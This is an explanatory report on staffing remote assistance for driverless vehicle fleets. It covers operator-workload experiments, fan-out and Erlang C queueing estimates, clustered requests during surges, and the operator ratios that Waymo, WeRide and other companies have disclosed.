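Between one and four vehicles approached roadworks at about 120 km/h (75 mph), and all sent requests for help at the same time. The participant had 120 seconds to guide them through. Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres, with a path already planned for the first 200. This was remote assistance because the vehicles controlled their own speed and avoided collisions. However, they followed the participant's path without checking whether it led out of the roadworks.

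Participants used three methods to set a path. In path planning, they chose from up to three paths that the system suggested. In waypoint guidance, they clicked a series of points, and in trajectory guidance, they drew a line with the mouse. Each participant tried every method with every number of requests, for a total of 12 trials and 30 requests. The screen could show two open requests side by side, but the participant could control only one vehicle at a time and had to switch between them.

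| Requests at once | Workload on a 20-point scale | Average deviation from the lane centre, compared with one request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | – |
| 2 | 7.77 | 17% more |
| 3 | 8.85 | 34% more |
| 4 | 9.54 | 25% more |

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. As the number of requests rose, participants also missed more of them and left vehicles waiting longer. Workload depended almost as much on the method as on the number of requests, with an average score of 6.06 for path planning and 9.74 for drawing a path. With four requests, drawing also led to far more missed requests than the other methods. If a company's system can find good paths for the vehicle to propose, each operator could therefore handle more requests.

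Colley and colleagues conclude that one to three simultaneous requests may be an appropriate range. Participants were less satisfied with two requests than with one, scoring two at 0.47 and one at −0.86 on a scale where lower scores are better. Colley and colleagues report the opposite and use it to narrow the ideal towards two.

The 0.47 may be a misprint for −0.47. Every participant tried every combination, so the average across the three methods should match the average across the four numbers of requests. With 0.47, they match only if three and four requests averaged about −0.96, which would make them more satisfying than one request despite the much higher workload. With −0.47, three and four requests would average a more plausible −0.49 or so. In either case, two requests are less satisfying than one, so the results suggest that people can manage two requests at once, but not that they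 prefer to.

Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier project called HAVOC, in which fifteen people had to both monitor ten automated trucks and help in five events, two of which required a steering wheel and pedals. Most of their complaints were about missing information. They wanted a view all around the truck and didn't know when it could resume driving by itself. Someone who helps one truck has to stop watching the other nine, at least for a while, an interruption that the Coventry experiment removed.

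### How far the results carry over to real operations

Neither experiment used professional remote operators. The Coventry participants were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring. The ROADS participants were aged 18 to 28, had never done remote control work and played video games for almost 13 hours a week on average. Training might raise the numbers in both experiments. It might also reduce the Coventry participants' tendency to intervene too often, since a trained operator would know how long a passenger normally takes to get out. ROADS also left out signal delay, which would make an operator's work harder.

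The Coventry participants monitored vehicles for only an hour in total, while Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts. The 12 ROADS trials contained at most 24 minutes of work, and Colley and colleagues caution that their results come from "alert and refreshed" operators. Neither study shows how performance changes after six hours of work or at four in the morning.

The Coventry vehicles also had problems much more often than a company would tolerate in a commercial service. With five vehicles, a Call Dilemma arose about every two minutes. If each vehicle needed help only once in ten hours, a person watching five would wait two hours on average between problems, and would have far less to do than the participants with three vehicles. Adding vehicles would keep that person busier but leave less time to look at each one. For a reliable fleet, there may be no number of vehicles that keeps a person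 alert and still lets them pay enough attention to each vehicle.

Removing the interaction task made the measurement clearer, but the result is not a staffing ratio. Suppose a company has 35 vehicles on the road and assigns seven to each monitor. It needs five monitors, and perhaps two more people to help the vehicles that the monitors hand over. That makes five vehicles per operator, even though each monitor watches seven. An unnecessary handover also had no consequence in the experiment, but in practice it would take up the time of the operator who receives it.

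The limit of five doesn't apply to operators who only answer requests, because they don't watch the rest of the fleet. If sixty vehicles each send a request every two hours, the operator receives one every two minutes on average, the same rate as the Call Dilemmas in the five-vehicle trial. Some of those requests would overlap, and the ROADS study's range of one to three is relevant there because it refers to open requests, not vehicles in service.

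*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* criticises commercial models with more than 30 vehicles per operator, and the same distinction matters there. Operators who had to watch every vehicle would have more than four times as many as the top of the best range in Coventry. But if they only answer requests, the Coventry result can't show that 30 is too many.

Some researchers want operators to receive more information and monitor vehicles more closely than they do in a request-only system. Feng, who worked on the earlier experiment with one and two vehicles, calls this a "proactive approach" and expects it to improve operators' situation awareness, so that they could anticipate problems, respond faster and make fewer bad decisions (NC State University, 2026). But it would also bring back the problem of divided attention, which request-only operators avoid. Feng's group has not yet tested the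 approach, and Feng says how many vehicles an operator can monitor safely is still an open question.

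## How many operators a fleet needs

A company whose operators only answer requests has much the same staffing problem as a telephone call centre. It needs to know how often requests arrive, how long each one takes and how long a vehicle can wait. A quick estimate called fan-out uses only the first two. An estimate that accounts for waiting also depends on the size of the fleet and on whether requests arrive one by one or all together.

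### Fan-out

Fan-out comes from robotics, where engineers use it to estimate how many robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it in 2003 as one of several measures of how much attention a robot demands. They measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on robot swarms, defines this as the time an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with the robot. Fan-out combines the two:

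fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

For a driverless taxi, the neglect time is the interval between the end of one request and the start of the next, and the interaction time is how long the operator spends on a request. Suppose each taxi sends one request per hour on the road, and each request takes 60 seconds. Each taxi then runs without help for 59 minutes of every hour, so fan-out is 60 vehicles per operator. Halving either the interaction time or the number of requests would raise it to 120.

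Handling time has to include the time an operator spends working out what is happening. Suppose an operator looks at camera images for 20 seconds before acting, and the company starts timing only at the first action. A recorded handling time of 60 seconds is then really 80, and fan-out drops to 45. Colley and colleagues, citing earlier work by Hashimoto, also list the burden of switching between vehicles as a consideration when one operator manages several.

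Olsen and Wood described how to measure the quantity in practice in *Fan-out*. In their experiments, people directed simulated robots in a search. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the number of robots a person could use in those experiments levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper's own experiments, with large swarms of simple robots, included some tasks that had no plateau. Neither eight nor 60 is therefore a general limit.

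### The chance of waiting

One operator serving 60 taxis would be busy for the whole hour. The operator could keep up if requests arrived exactly a minute apart, but if two arrive within ten seconds of each other, the second vehicle has to wait. An earlier quiet minute doesn't make up for this, because the operator can't answer requests in advance.

Call centres deal with the problem using the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller can't get an immediate answer. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applied it to remote operators. The calculation starts with the offered load, A, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. It equals the average number of operators who would be busy if no request ever had to wait. With N operators on duty, the formula is:

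chance of waiting = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

and S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

The symbol N! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to N. The formula works only if N is larger than A. Otherwise requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, and the queue keeps growing.

A fleet with 100 taxis on the road, again with one request per taxi per hour and 60 seconds per request, sends 100 requests an hour, so A is 100 × 1/60, or 1.67. With four operators, S is 1 + 1.67 + 1.39 + 0.77, or 4.83, and X is 0.55. The chance that a request has to wait is 0.55 ÷ (4.83 + 0.55), or about 10%.

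| Operators on duty | Vehicles per operator | Share of time busy | Chance that a request waits | Average wait if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 83% | 76% | 180 s |
| 3 | 33 | 56% | 30% | 45 s |
| 4 | 25 | 42% | 10% | 26 s |
| 5 | 20 | 33% | 3% | 18 s |

Two operators could eventually answer every request from this fleet, since dividing its 100 vehicles by the fan-out of 60 gives less than two. But three-quarters of the vehicles would have to wait, for three minutes on average. A third operator cuts that average to 45 seconds. Most companies would presumably want at least four, even though with four, each would be idle for more than half the shift.

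With four operators, about ten requests an hour have to wait, and roughly one of them waits longer than a minute. A company whose taxis often stop in awkward places, such as across a tram line, would need a fifth operator.

The result is also sensitive to the handling time. If requests take three minutes instead of one, the load rises to 5, and five operators can no longer keep up. The company would need nine operators, or one for every 11 vehicles, to cut the chance of waiting to about 8%.

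For simplicity, the formula assumes that requests are independent and arrive at a steady rate, and that any free operator can take any request. It also assumes that handling times vary widely around their average, with many short requests and a few long ones. Because the rate is assumed to be steady, a company whose traffic doubles on Friday evening has to use the request rate for that evening rather than the weekly average.

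### Larger pools need fewer operators per vehicle

A fleet of 3,000 taxis with the same request rate and handling time has a load of 50. With 60 operators, the chance that a request has to wait is just under 12%, and with 61 it is 9%, so about 60 operators provide roughly the same service as four did for the small fleet. Each operator now covers 50 vehicles instead of 25. The whole improvement comes from pooling, which means letting every operator answer requests from the entire fleet.

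If the company instead split the 3,000 taxis into 30 groups of 100, each with its own four operators, it would need 120 people. On a typical evening, some groups would have requests waiting while operators in other groups sat idle. In a single pool, the idle operators could take those requests.

As a rule of thumb, a fleet with about a 10% chance of waiting needs roughly as many operators as its load plus 1.4 times the square root of that load. The saving grows with fleet size because the load rises in proportion to the fleet, while the reserve above it rises only with the square root of the load. The small fleet needs a little over two operators in reserve for a load of 1.67, and the large one needs about ten for a load of 50.

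Requests that have to wait also get an answer sooner in the large pool. The average wait is about six seconds, compared with 26 in the four-person pool, because one of the 60 operators is always about to finish.

But a large pool has less slack. Its 60 operators are busy 83% of the time, and a 20% rise in requests would keep all of them constantly busy. The small fleet's four operators would reach that point only after a rise of almost 140%. A company that reports 50 vehicles per operator may therefore give excellent service on ordinary days, yet be closer to running out of free operators when requests surge than a small competitor that reports 25. Operators who are busy for 50 minutes of every hour may also tire more quickly over a long shift, which the formula leaves out.

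Pooling works only to the extent that operators are interchangeable. If half of them know only Phoenix, or are trained on only one type of vehicle, the company in effect has two smaller pools.

### Where the numbers come from

One request per hour and 60 seconds per request are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. Researchers who estimated national staffing needs also had to assume their inputs, and chose very different ones.

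Goodall earlier estimated that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. He assumed one request for every 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request, which gives a fan-out of about 4,760, almost 80 times the figure in the taxi example. The ratio of vehicles on the road to operators employed is much lower, about 600 to one, because his total includes the operators on every shift.

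The 397 hours are the average driving time between disengagements for Waymo's test vehicles in California in 2018. A disengagement occurs when the automated driving system stops driving during a test or a safety driver in the vehicle takes over. A driverless taxi that requests remote help with an empty bag hasn't disengaged, because its own system remains in charge. Requests for remote assistance could therefore be far more frequent than disengagements, and a staffing estimate based on disengagements would then be too low.

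Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, used the same kind of data for a more elaborate proposal. They assumed that driverless vehicles make up 10% of the fleet, disengage once every 11,000 miles and need ten minutes of help each time. They then calculated how many people American cities would need at the busiest time of day:

| Metropolitan area | Miles driven per year, all vehicles | Operators, standard arrivals | Bursty arrivals | Highly bursty arrivals |
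|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 93.5 billion | 103 | 111 | 122 |
| Los Angeles | 71.8 billion | 83 | 89 | 100 |
| Phoenix | 31.4 billion | 43 | 47 | 54 |

The column for standard arrivals shows the effect of pooling. New York has three times as much driving as Phoenix but needs only 2.4 times as many operators.

Hampshire and colleagues also claim that one remote operator could replace about 14,840 drivers. They assign one operator to every 200 million miles driven per year and divide that mileage by the 13,476 miles an average American drives. The result is a poor guide to how many vehicles one operator can oversee, because most of those drivers' cars are parked at any moment. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimates for individual cities. New York's figures work out at about 908 million miles per operator, or 91 million counting only the driverless tenth of the traffic.

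In one of the two queueing models behind their estimates, the "blocking" model, a request is turned away if every operator is busy. The second model, in which requests queue, is more realistic, because a taxi stopped in a traffic lane stays there even if no operator is free. For the fleet of 100 taxis with four operators, a blocking model would turn away about 6% of requests, whereas 10% would wait under Erlang C.

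### Borrowing from air traffic control

Hampshire and colleagues proposed a nationwide remote support system organised like air traffic control. Local, regional and national centres would share the work, and responsibility for a vehicle would pass from one centre to the next as it travelled. They suggested that a private firm under contract to the federal government could run the system, and pointed to Canada, where a private non-profit organisation runs air traffic control. They also wanted common technical standards and a licensing standard for operators.

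As an alternative, they consider having each company run a centre for its own vehicles. This would let companies compete on safety, but the centres might not be able to communicate with one another. It would also take more operators in total, because each company's pool would be smaller.

Remote operation resembles air traffic control more in its organisation than in its workload. A controller follows every aircraft in a sector, whereas the staffing figures are based on operators doing nothing for a vehicle until it needs help, even though Hampshire and colleagues call the system "remote monitoring". Watching every vehicle would take many more operators, as the Coventry range of five to seven vehicles per person suggests.

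Hampshire and colleagues accept that one remote person would be too slow to step in just before a collision, so they propose asking several people in advance. The vehicle's software would estimate how likely it was to need help in the next 10 to 30 seconds. If the chance was high enough, the control centre would generate several versions of what might happen and give them to people in driving simulators. The vehicle would receive their responses as a small library and use whichever matched events.

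Hampshire and colleagues argue that such a system could have helped in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The vehicle's sensors detected her six seconds before the crash, but for most of that time its software failed to identify her with confidence. They allow up to five seconds for the whole exchange, so the answer could have arrived one second before impact, too late to stop a car travelling at 43 mph, which takes almost three seconds of hard braking. They cite much faster responses in laboratory experiments and hope to bring the total below half a second, but acknowledge that those experiments used simple, fully controlled problems.

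The scheme changes the staffing calculation. A single predicted problem creates work for several operators at once, so the assumption that requests are independent no longer holds.

### Requests that arrive together

Requests for ordinary remote assistance can also come in clusters. A crash that closes a main road may stop ten taxis within a minute, and a faulty map update or a failed mobile network may stop hundreds. A power cut that knocks out traffic lights across a city can have the same effect, as one did in San Francisco.

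Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025), in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, studied the general problem of how many staff a service needs when jobs join the queue in batches. They found that staffing must rise in direct proportion to batch size. If it rises more slowly, waiting becomes almost certain as the batches grow. They also found that when batches are large, customers can still have to wait even if staff are idle most of the time.

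The fleet of 100 taxis shows why. Suppose its 100 requests an hour arrive as ten batches of ten. The load is still 1.67, and five operators would still be busy only a third of the time. But at most five vehicles in each batch get an immediate answer, so at least half of all requests have to wait, compared with 3% when they arrived independently.

Answering every vehicle immediately when requests come in batches of ten would take at least ten operators, who would be busy about 17% of the time. Batches of 20 would take at least 20 operators. The square-root rule doesn't help here because it relies on busy and quiet moments in different parts of the fleet cancelling out, and ten taxis behind the same crash all need help at the same moment.

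The workload also varies more when requests arrive in batches. Suppose there are enough operators that no request has to wait, and handling times vary as in Erlang C. If requests are independent, the variance of the number of open requests (the square of its standard deviation) equals the load. If they arrive in batches of n, the variance is the load multiplied by (n + 1) ÷ 2. The standard deviation rises from about 1.3 open requests for independent requests to about 3.0 for batches of ten. The average stays at 1.67, so a company that publishes only its average workload would report the same figure in both cases.

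The estimates for New York and Los Angeles show a much smaller effect. Hampshire and colleagues, including Daw and Pender, calculated that highly bursty arrivals raise the number of operators from 103 to 122 in New York (18%) and from 83 to 100 in Los Angeles (20%). They assumed that each disengagement needs only one operator, and described the totals as a lower bound because early services might assign several people to each problem. If every disengagement needed five people at once, the increase would be several hundred per cent.

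Daw and colleagues tested their results on Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City, where new cases reached the tracers in batches. The agency had hired more people than national guidelines recommended, and they found significant benefits from this. They also suggested that a smoother flow of cases could have improved the service further. During a power cut, a taxi company can similarly limit the surge in requests to its operators by not sending more vehicles into the affected area.

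### A tenfold surge

A longer disruption raises the request rate for hours. If traffic lights failed across the city and the 100 taxis needed help ten times as often, they would send 1,000 requests an hour. Five operators, taking 60 seconds per request, can clear 300 an hour. The queue would grow by almost 12 vehicles a minute at first, so most of the fleet could be stopped within about 15 minutes.

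The queue then stops growing, because a taxi that is already waiting doesn't send another request. At that point, about 30 of the 100 taxis are driving, five are getting help and 65 are waiting. Each taxi drives for six minutes to the next dark junction, waits for 13 and gets one minute of help. The operators answer 300 requests an hour throughout. Someone who looked only at that number would see a threefold increase and miss that two-thirds of the fleet was stuck.

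To bring the chance of waiting back to 10%, the company would need 23 operators. This is less than ten times the four needed for the same service on a normal day, because a busier pool is more efficient. But only five operators would already be on duty, so another 18 would have to be at their desks within minutes. A company could keep staff on call, train other employees to help or borrow operators from a city without a power cut. Borrowing works only if the other cities are quiet and the borrowed staff know the vehicles. It would not work if a software fault affected the whole fleet, because every city would need its own operators.

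Handling time may also change during a surge. It could rise because congested streets are harder to understand through a camera, or because operators also have to deal with anxious passengers. It could fall if one answer applies to many vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that sending one command to several robots greatly reduces the interaction time for each. If an operator could confirm a road closure once for all ten taxis waiting behind it, ten requests would become one, but a mistake would affect all ten taxis.

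Goodall describes the extreme case, in which a government locks down a whole city during an emergency by closing roads on digital maps or blocking wireless signals. If the automated driving systems refused to move and passengers had no controls, every vehicle would need a remote driver. Goodall estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. The 19,072 operators who could serve the whole country on a normal day could cover only 13% of them, even if all were on duty at once, and none if wireless signals were blocked.

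### Remote driving needs far more people

A remote driver is occupied for as long as the vehicle moves, so the number of vehicles per operator depends mainly on how long vehicles stand still. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) calculates this ratio for trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland. In the simulation, a remote driver takes over a truck when it is ready to leave, drives it to its next stop and is free for another truck while the first one loads or unloads. If no driver is available, the truck waits for one.

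Madadi and colleagues based their simulated truck journeys on trip records from Dutch transport companies. They assumed that 1% of these journeys used remote driving, which came to 1,244 tours a day of about four trips each. They allowed up to three minutes for a driver to take over a truck and get an overview of the situation. Following the European rules for truck drivers, the simulation required a 45-minute rest after at most 4.5 hours of driving. Drivers could also take this rest as ten-minute breaks after individual trips.

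Madadi and colleagues give their results as operators per vehicle. The table also shows vehicles per operator:

| Operators per vehicle | Vehicles per operator | Operating hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 9 hours from midnight | All tours completed, with almost no waiting |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9 hours from midnight | Over 90% of tours completed on time; average wait of 4 to 10 minutes |
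| 0.45 | 2.2 | 9 hours from 8 a.m. | Over 95% of the distance completed on time; average wait of 10 to 15 minutes |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 24 hours from midnight | Average wait of 4 to 12 minutes |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 9 hours from 5 a.m. | Average wait of 85 minutes; the work took 86% longer |

Fan-out would have given a similar result. An average tour lasted 7.4 hours, of which about 3.7 were driving, so a remote driver could serve at most two trucks in turn. The taxi example allows 25 to 50 vehicles per operator because a taxi needs its operator for one minute in every 60, while a remotely driven truck needs one for about half its tour.

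The last two rows show how much a ratio depends on operating hours. In the 24-hour scenario, 250 operators drove 800 trucks, but many of the trucks ran at different times of day. The simulated operators also took breaks but never finished a shift, so a real company would need several people to fill each of the 250 positions.

A company can also use fewer operators if it accepts some delay. With 0.6 operators per vehicle, it would save 40% of its driving labour without holding up its trucks. With 0.5, it would save 47%, even after allowing for the longer working day caused by delays. The calculation assumes equal pay for truck drivers and remote drivers, and it leaves out the costs of late deliveries, parking and idle trucks. It also leaves out truck drivers' other work, such as looking after the cargo and dealing with customers. Somebody would still have to do this work, so the true saving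 would be smaller.

Madadi and colleagues suggest that companies could put operations centres in different time zones and run trucks around the clock without anyone working at night. But when operators drive the trucks remotely, the longer distance would add latency to every steering correction.

When a company combines monitoring with remote driving, an operator who has to drive one vehicle can't watch the rest. Colley and colleagues quote Hashimoto's question of how many extra operators the company needs at that moment. For a group of N vehicles, it could need as many as N − 1, if each of the other vehicles also needs a driver.

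### What a company would have to publish

A ratio such as 50 vehicles per operator can't be judged by itself. In the examples above, 50 meant a 12% chance of waiting about six seconds in a fleet of 3,000 taxis, and a 76% chance of waiting three minutes in a fleet of 100. To check a company's ratio, an outsider would need the following figures for the same hours, including the busiest ones:

| Figure | Why it is needed |
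|---|---|
| Vehicles in service and operators at their desks | They give the ratio itself, without parked vehicles or staff on a break |
| Requests per vehicle-hour | Multiplied by the number of vehicles, they give the number of requests the operators face |
| Handling time, from first look to final answer | With the request rate, it gives the load |
| Waiting times, including the longest 1% | They show whether the staffing works in practice |
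| The largest number of requests in any five minutes | It shows how strongly requests cluster |
| Time spent on remote driving and other duties | An operator who is driving or talking to passengers can't answer requests |

The company would also have to say which operators can serve which vehicles, because 60 people in six separate teams don't provide the same service as 60 in one pool. Waymo and Motional already measure some of these times.

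An outsider could use these numbers to calculate the expected waits and compare them with the recorded ones. Suppose a company with 3,000 vehicles on the road reports one request per vehicle-hour, a handling time of 60 seconds and 60 operators on duty. About 12% of requests should have to wait. If the company's records show that 40% waited, requests are arriving in clusters, the handling time is longer than reported, or some of the 60 operators are busy with other work. The five-minute peaks and the hours spent on other duties would help to identify the cause.

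## How Waymo and its competitors share operators among vehicles

None of the seven companies that replied to Markey gave him the figures needed for such a check. In their letters, they did explain how operators get their work and what operators can do to a vehicle. Waymo has also published enough about its fleet for a rough estimate of its staffing.

### A Waymo request from start to finish

A Waymo vehicle in an ambiguous situation may send a request even if its system could confidently proceed alone. Some requests only need an agent to check whether the car is empty or clean, while harder ones need a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a request goes only to a free agent who has passed the test for that type. A vehicle that needs a path may therefore wait even when agents qualified only for the simpler checks are free.

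The agent looks at the scene and answers, and the vehicle decides whether and when to act on it. In Waymo's example, the vehicle that held back for a cyclist reversed to make room once the road was clear. The agent then suggested that it rejoin the road, and it did. A company could count this episode as one request or two.

The agent then returns to the pool. Agents who feel tired can log out, and the software reassigns their tasks. Waymo measures agents by correctness and handling time. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certificate at once and needs further training before answering live requests again.

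Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the system was like "phone a friend", according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026). The comparison fits in that the vehicle makes the final decision, but by Waymo's account its system resolves most requests before the remote agent answers. For example, a delivery van blocking the lane might drive off while the agent is still looking at the pictures.

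Other requests hold the vehicle up. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars, that a vehicle asking for confirmation at an unlit traffic signal waits until an agent responds. Counting both kinds of request together is a poor measure of workload, because one that disappears after two seconds may take almost no human time, whereas one that keeps a car at a junction needs an agent every time.

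Waymo's Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, handles collisions and other complex events, while agents in the Philippines take simpler requests. The team has the 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder. Using this tool is closer to driving than anything else Waymo's agents do, because the agent prompts a particular movement rather than just answering a question, though Waymo doesn't regard it as remote driving.

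In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. Its auditors spent several days at one of the centres and assessed, among other things, whether the agents' work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices follow the industry consortium's guidance on remote assistance.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 vehicles

Waymo kept its staffing numbers confidential until February 2026, as Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* noted. On 17 February, Waymo announced that it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. The newsletter The AV Market Strategist calculated that this was about 43 vehicles per agent and concluded that Waymo was ahead of its Chinese competitors. Human Progress republished that conclusion.

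Because the 43 counts the whole fleet, Waymo's mileage gives a better estimate of the vehicles in service per operator. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. If all 3,000 cars had been in service day and night, they would have averaged only about 8 mph, including stops. The faster the cars were on average, the fewer of them must have been on the road:

| Assumed average speed, including stops | Vehicles in service at an average moment | Vehicles per operator |
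|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2,380 | 34 |
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 |

These are averages for a whole week. The ratio on a busy Friday evening would be higher, unless Waymo also had more agents on duty then.

Waymo withholds its request rate, but the same numbers set an upper limit on the help each trip received. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is one hour for every 340 miles, or 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly trips. The true average must be lower, possibly much lower, because a pool of agents needs some idle time to answer quickly, and the total also includes the hours the Event Response Team spends on collisions and towing.

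The newsletter is therefore right that 70 people could not be driving the fleet remotely. But its figure of 43 does not measure how many cars a person can monitor, because Waymo's agents only answer requests.

The ratio also doesn't measure safety. It rises if the cars need less help, but it also rises if the company lets them wait longer for help or if they fail to request it when they should. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it, so such an error can leave the operators' workload unchanged. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that what matters is whether the vehicle and its remote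 assistant are acceptably safe together.

The number of people on duty is also easy to confuse with the number employed. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (September 2026) says that Waymo employs only 70 remote agents. If each works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs at least 294 to keep 70 on duty at all times.

Jalopnik puts the fleet at more than 3,800 vehicles by then, and the recall figure is about 50% higher than February's 3,000. Updating the ratio with either figure would require a count of agents from the same month. Waymo may have hired more agents as the fleet grew, or its cars may have needed less help per mile.

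### Who watches, who answers and who may drive

The seven companies describe similar systems, although some of their wording leaves doubt about who watches the vehicles:

| Company | Before a vehicle asks for help | What operators can do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Operators wait for a request | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Unclear | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve the vehicle's proposal | No |
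| Motional | Operators wait for a request | Approve a plan, suggest another path, or direct the vehicle to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | Operators support vehicles that are uncertain, but also "supervise" them | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | Operators watch the queue of requests | Give advice, change the path, send short commands, talk to riders | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Agents wait in a pool | Answer questions and suggest paths; the response team also has the 2 mph tool | No, according to Waymo |
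| Zoox | Operators "monitor" the fleet but stay out of the loop | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No |

May Mobility's entry is unclear because its letter mentions the rate at which "our RAA team initiates sessions" (RAA stands for remote assistance agents). If agents can open a session without a request, some of them may be watching vehicles. But the phrase may just be loose wording, since the letter also describes agents approving choices the vehicle has proposed.

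Tesla's operators monitor a list of help requests. They can't connect to a car until the software assigns them one. They can then use short commands, such as locking the doors, rebooting a system, changing the destination, or nudging the car forwards or backwards. The nudge resembles Waymo's 2 mph tool. Direct control is separate from these commands and is a last resort.

Tesla allows direct control so that an operator can promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. At 10 mph, the operator could move it 200 metres in about 45 seconds, during which they can't answer any other request. A Motional vehicle that nobody can help remotely stays where it is until someone from the company arrives. It may block a street for much longer, but the operator is free to help other vehicles. Tesla thus needs more operator time for its worst cases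 and perhaps less field staff time.

Of the seven companies that replied, only Zoox mentioned limiting the number of vehicles to suit the number of operators. It tracks how busy its operators are at each centre. If they are too busy, it can call in more operators, transfer requests to another centre or make fewer taxis available. In a surge, having fewer taxis on the road would reduce new requests, but taxis already stuck would still need help.

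Outside this group, the driverless truck company Bot Auto gives its remote assistants a different mix of duties. According to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, they actively monitor operations, confirm a truck's status, and speak to police and firefighters. They can also switch on the hazard lights or help shut a truck down if an officer asks. Bot Auto says none of this is part of the dynamic driving task. J3016 counts signalling with lights as part of that task, but this matters little if the truck has already stopped. The monitoring matters more for staffing, because it takes up an operator's attention even when no truck needs help.

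### How Motional's requests changed

Motional gave Markey percentages instead of a request rate. Static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions to about 6%, which the company attributed to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. Motional can also use the path plans its operators have reviewed as training data, so that its vehicles learn to handle similar situations alone.

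The percentages in the letter don't show how much less help Motional's vehicles need, because they fit both a large drop in interactions and no drop at all. Suppose there were 100 interactions over a certain distance in 2022, 90 for static obstacles and ten for other reasons. If other reasons still account for ten over the same distance, the total has fallen to about 11, almost 90% fewer. If they now account for 94, perhaps because the vehicles drive in busier places, the total is still 100.

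Handling time may also have changed. An operator can recognise an empty bag in seconds, and if such easy cases have disappeared, the average remaining request probably takes longer. A company that receives far fewer requests could then cut its staff by a much smaller proportion.

### Ratios from China, and from Cruise in 2023

Chinese companies have been more willing to state a ratio, often to investors. WeRide (2026), which develops driverless taxis and buses, discussed its annual results in an earnings call on 23 March. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the company put the ratio at 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from ten a year earlier. KrASIA's *WeRide revenue surges on robotaxi growth but losses remain high* also reports a fourfold improvement.

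Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, had reached 20 vehicles per operator by its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025, according to Human Progress, and aimed for 30 by the end of that year. Elektroniktidningen still reported 20 vehicles per operator in March 2026. Pony.ai may have missed its target, or the later report may have repeated the older number.

City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* reports that remote cloud monitoring has replaced the safety operators inside Baidu's Apollo Go cars, but it gives no ratio of remote operators to cars. The saving on labour depends heavily on that ratio. Compared with having an operator in every car, Baidu would need a third as many people on duty if each remote operator covered three cars, and a fortieth as many if each covered 40.

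WeRide's ratio of 40 vehicles per operator looks close to Waymo's 43, and Elektroniktidningen puts the two companies at the same level, while noting that they drive in different places and that their services probably differ in many details. The comparison is weak because WeRide stated its own ratio, whereas outsiders calculated Waymo's from its whole fleet. The article also describes WeRide's operators both as monitoring vehicles and as answering cars that "phone home". If each operator did watch 40 cars, that would be more than four times the largest number in the Coventry experiment. Chinese regulators had also loosened an earlier limit on the ratio, which may partly explain WeRide's rise from ten to 40.

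A single figure can also hide large differences between places. WeRide had one operator for every three cars in Saudi Arabia at the time, according to Elektroniktidningen. It reported more than 800 robotaxis in China. If each operator there handled 40 cars, 800 cars would need 20 operators. A hypothetical 100 cars in Saudi Arabia would need another 33, bringing the overall ratio down to about 17 cars per operator. A company's overall ratio could therefore fall as it expands into many new cities at once, even if the ratio improves in every city.

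Waymo could face a milder version of this in Washington, D.C., where it hopes to start a service. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, told Colorado Politics that driverless cars there would cause traffic jams unlike any the city had seen. Motorcades, protests and frequent road closures can leave many cars needing an operator's help at once.

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, wrote on the website Hacker News that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise also confirmed that a car started a remote assistance session about every four to five miles. Vogt said, as Waymo has, that many sessions ended before a person looked at them. Cruise had already suspended its driverless service after a crash in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the business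 in 2024.

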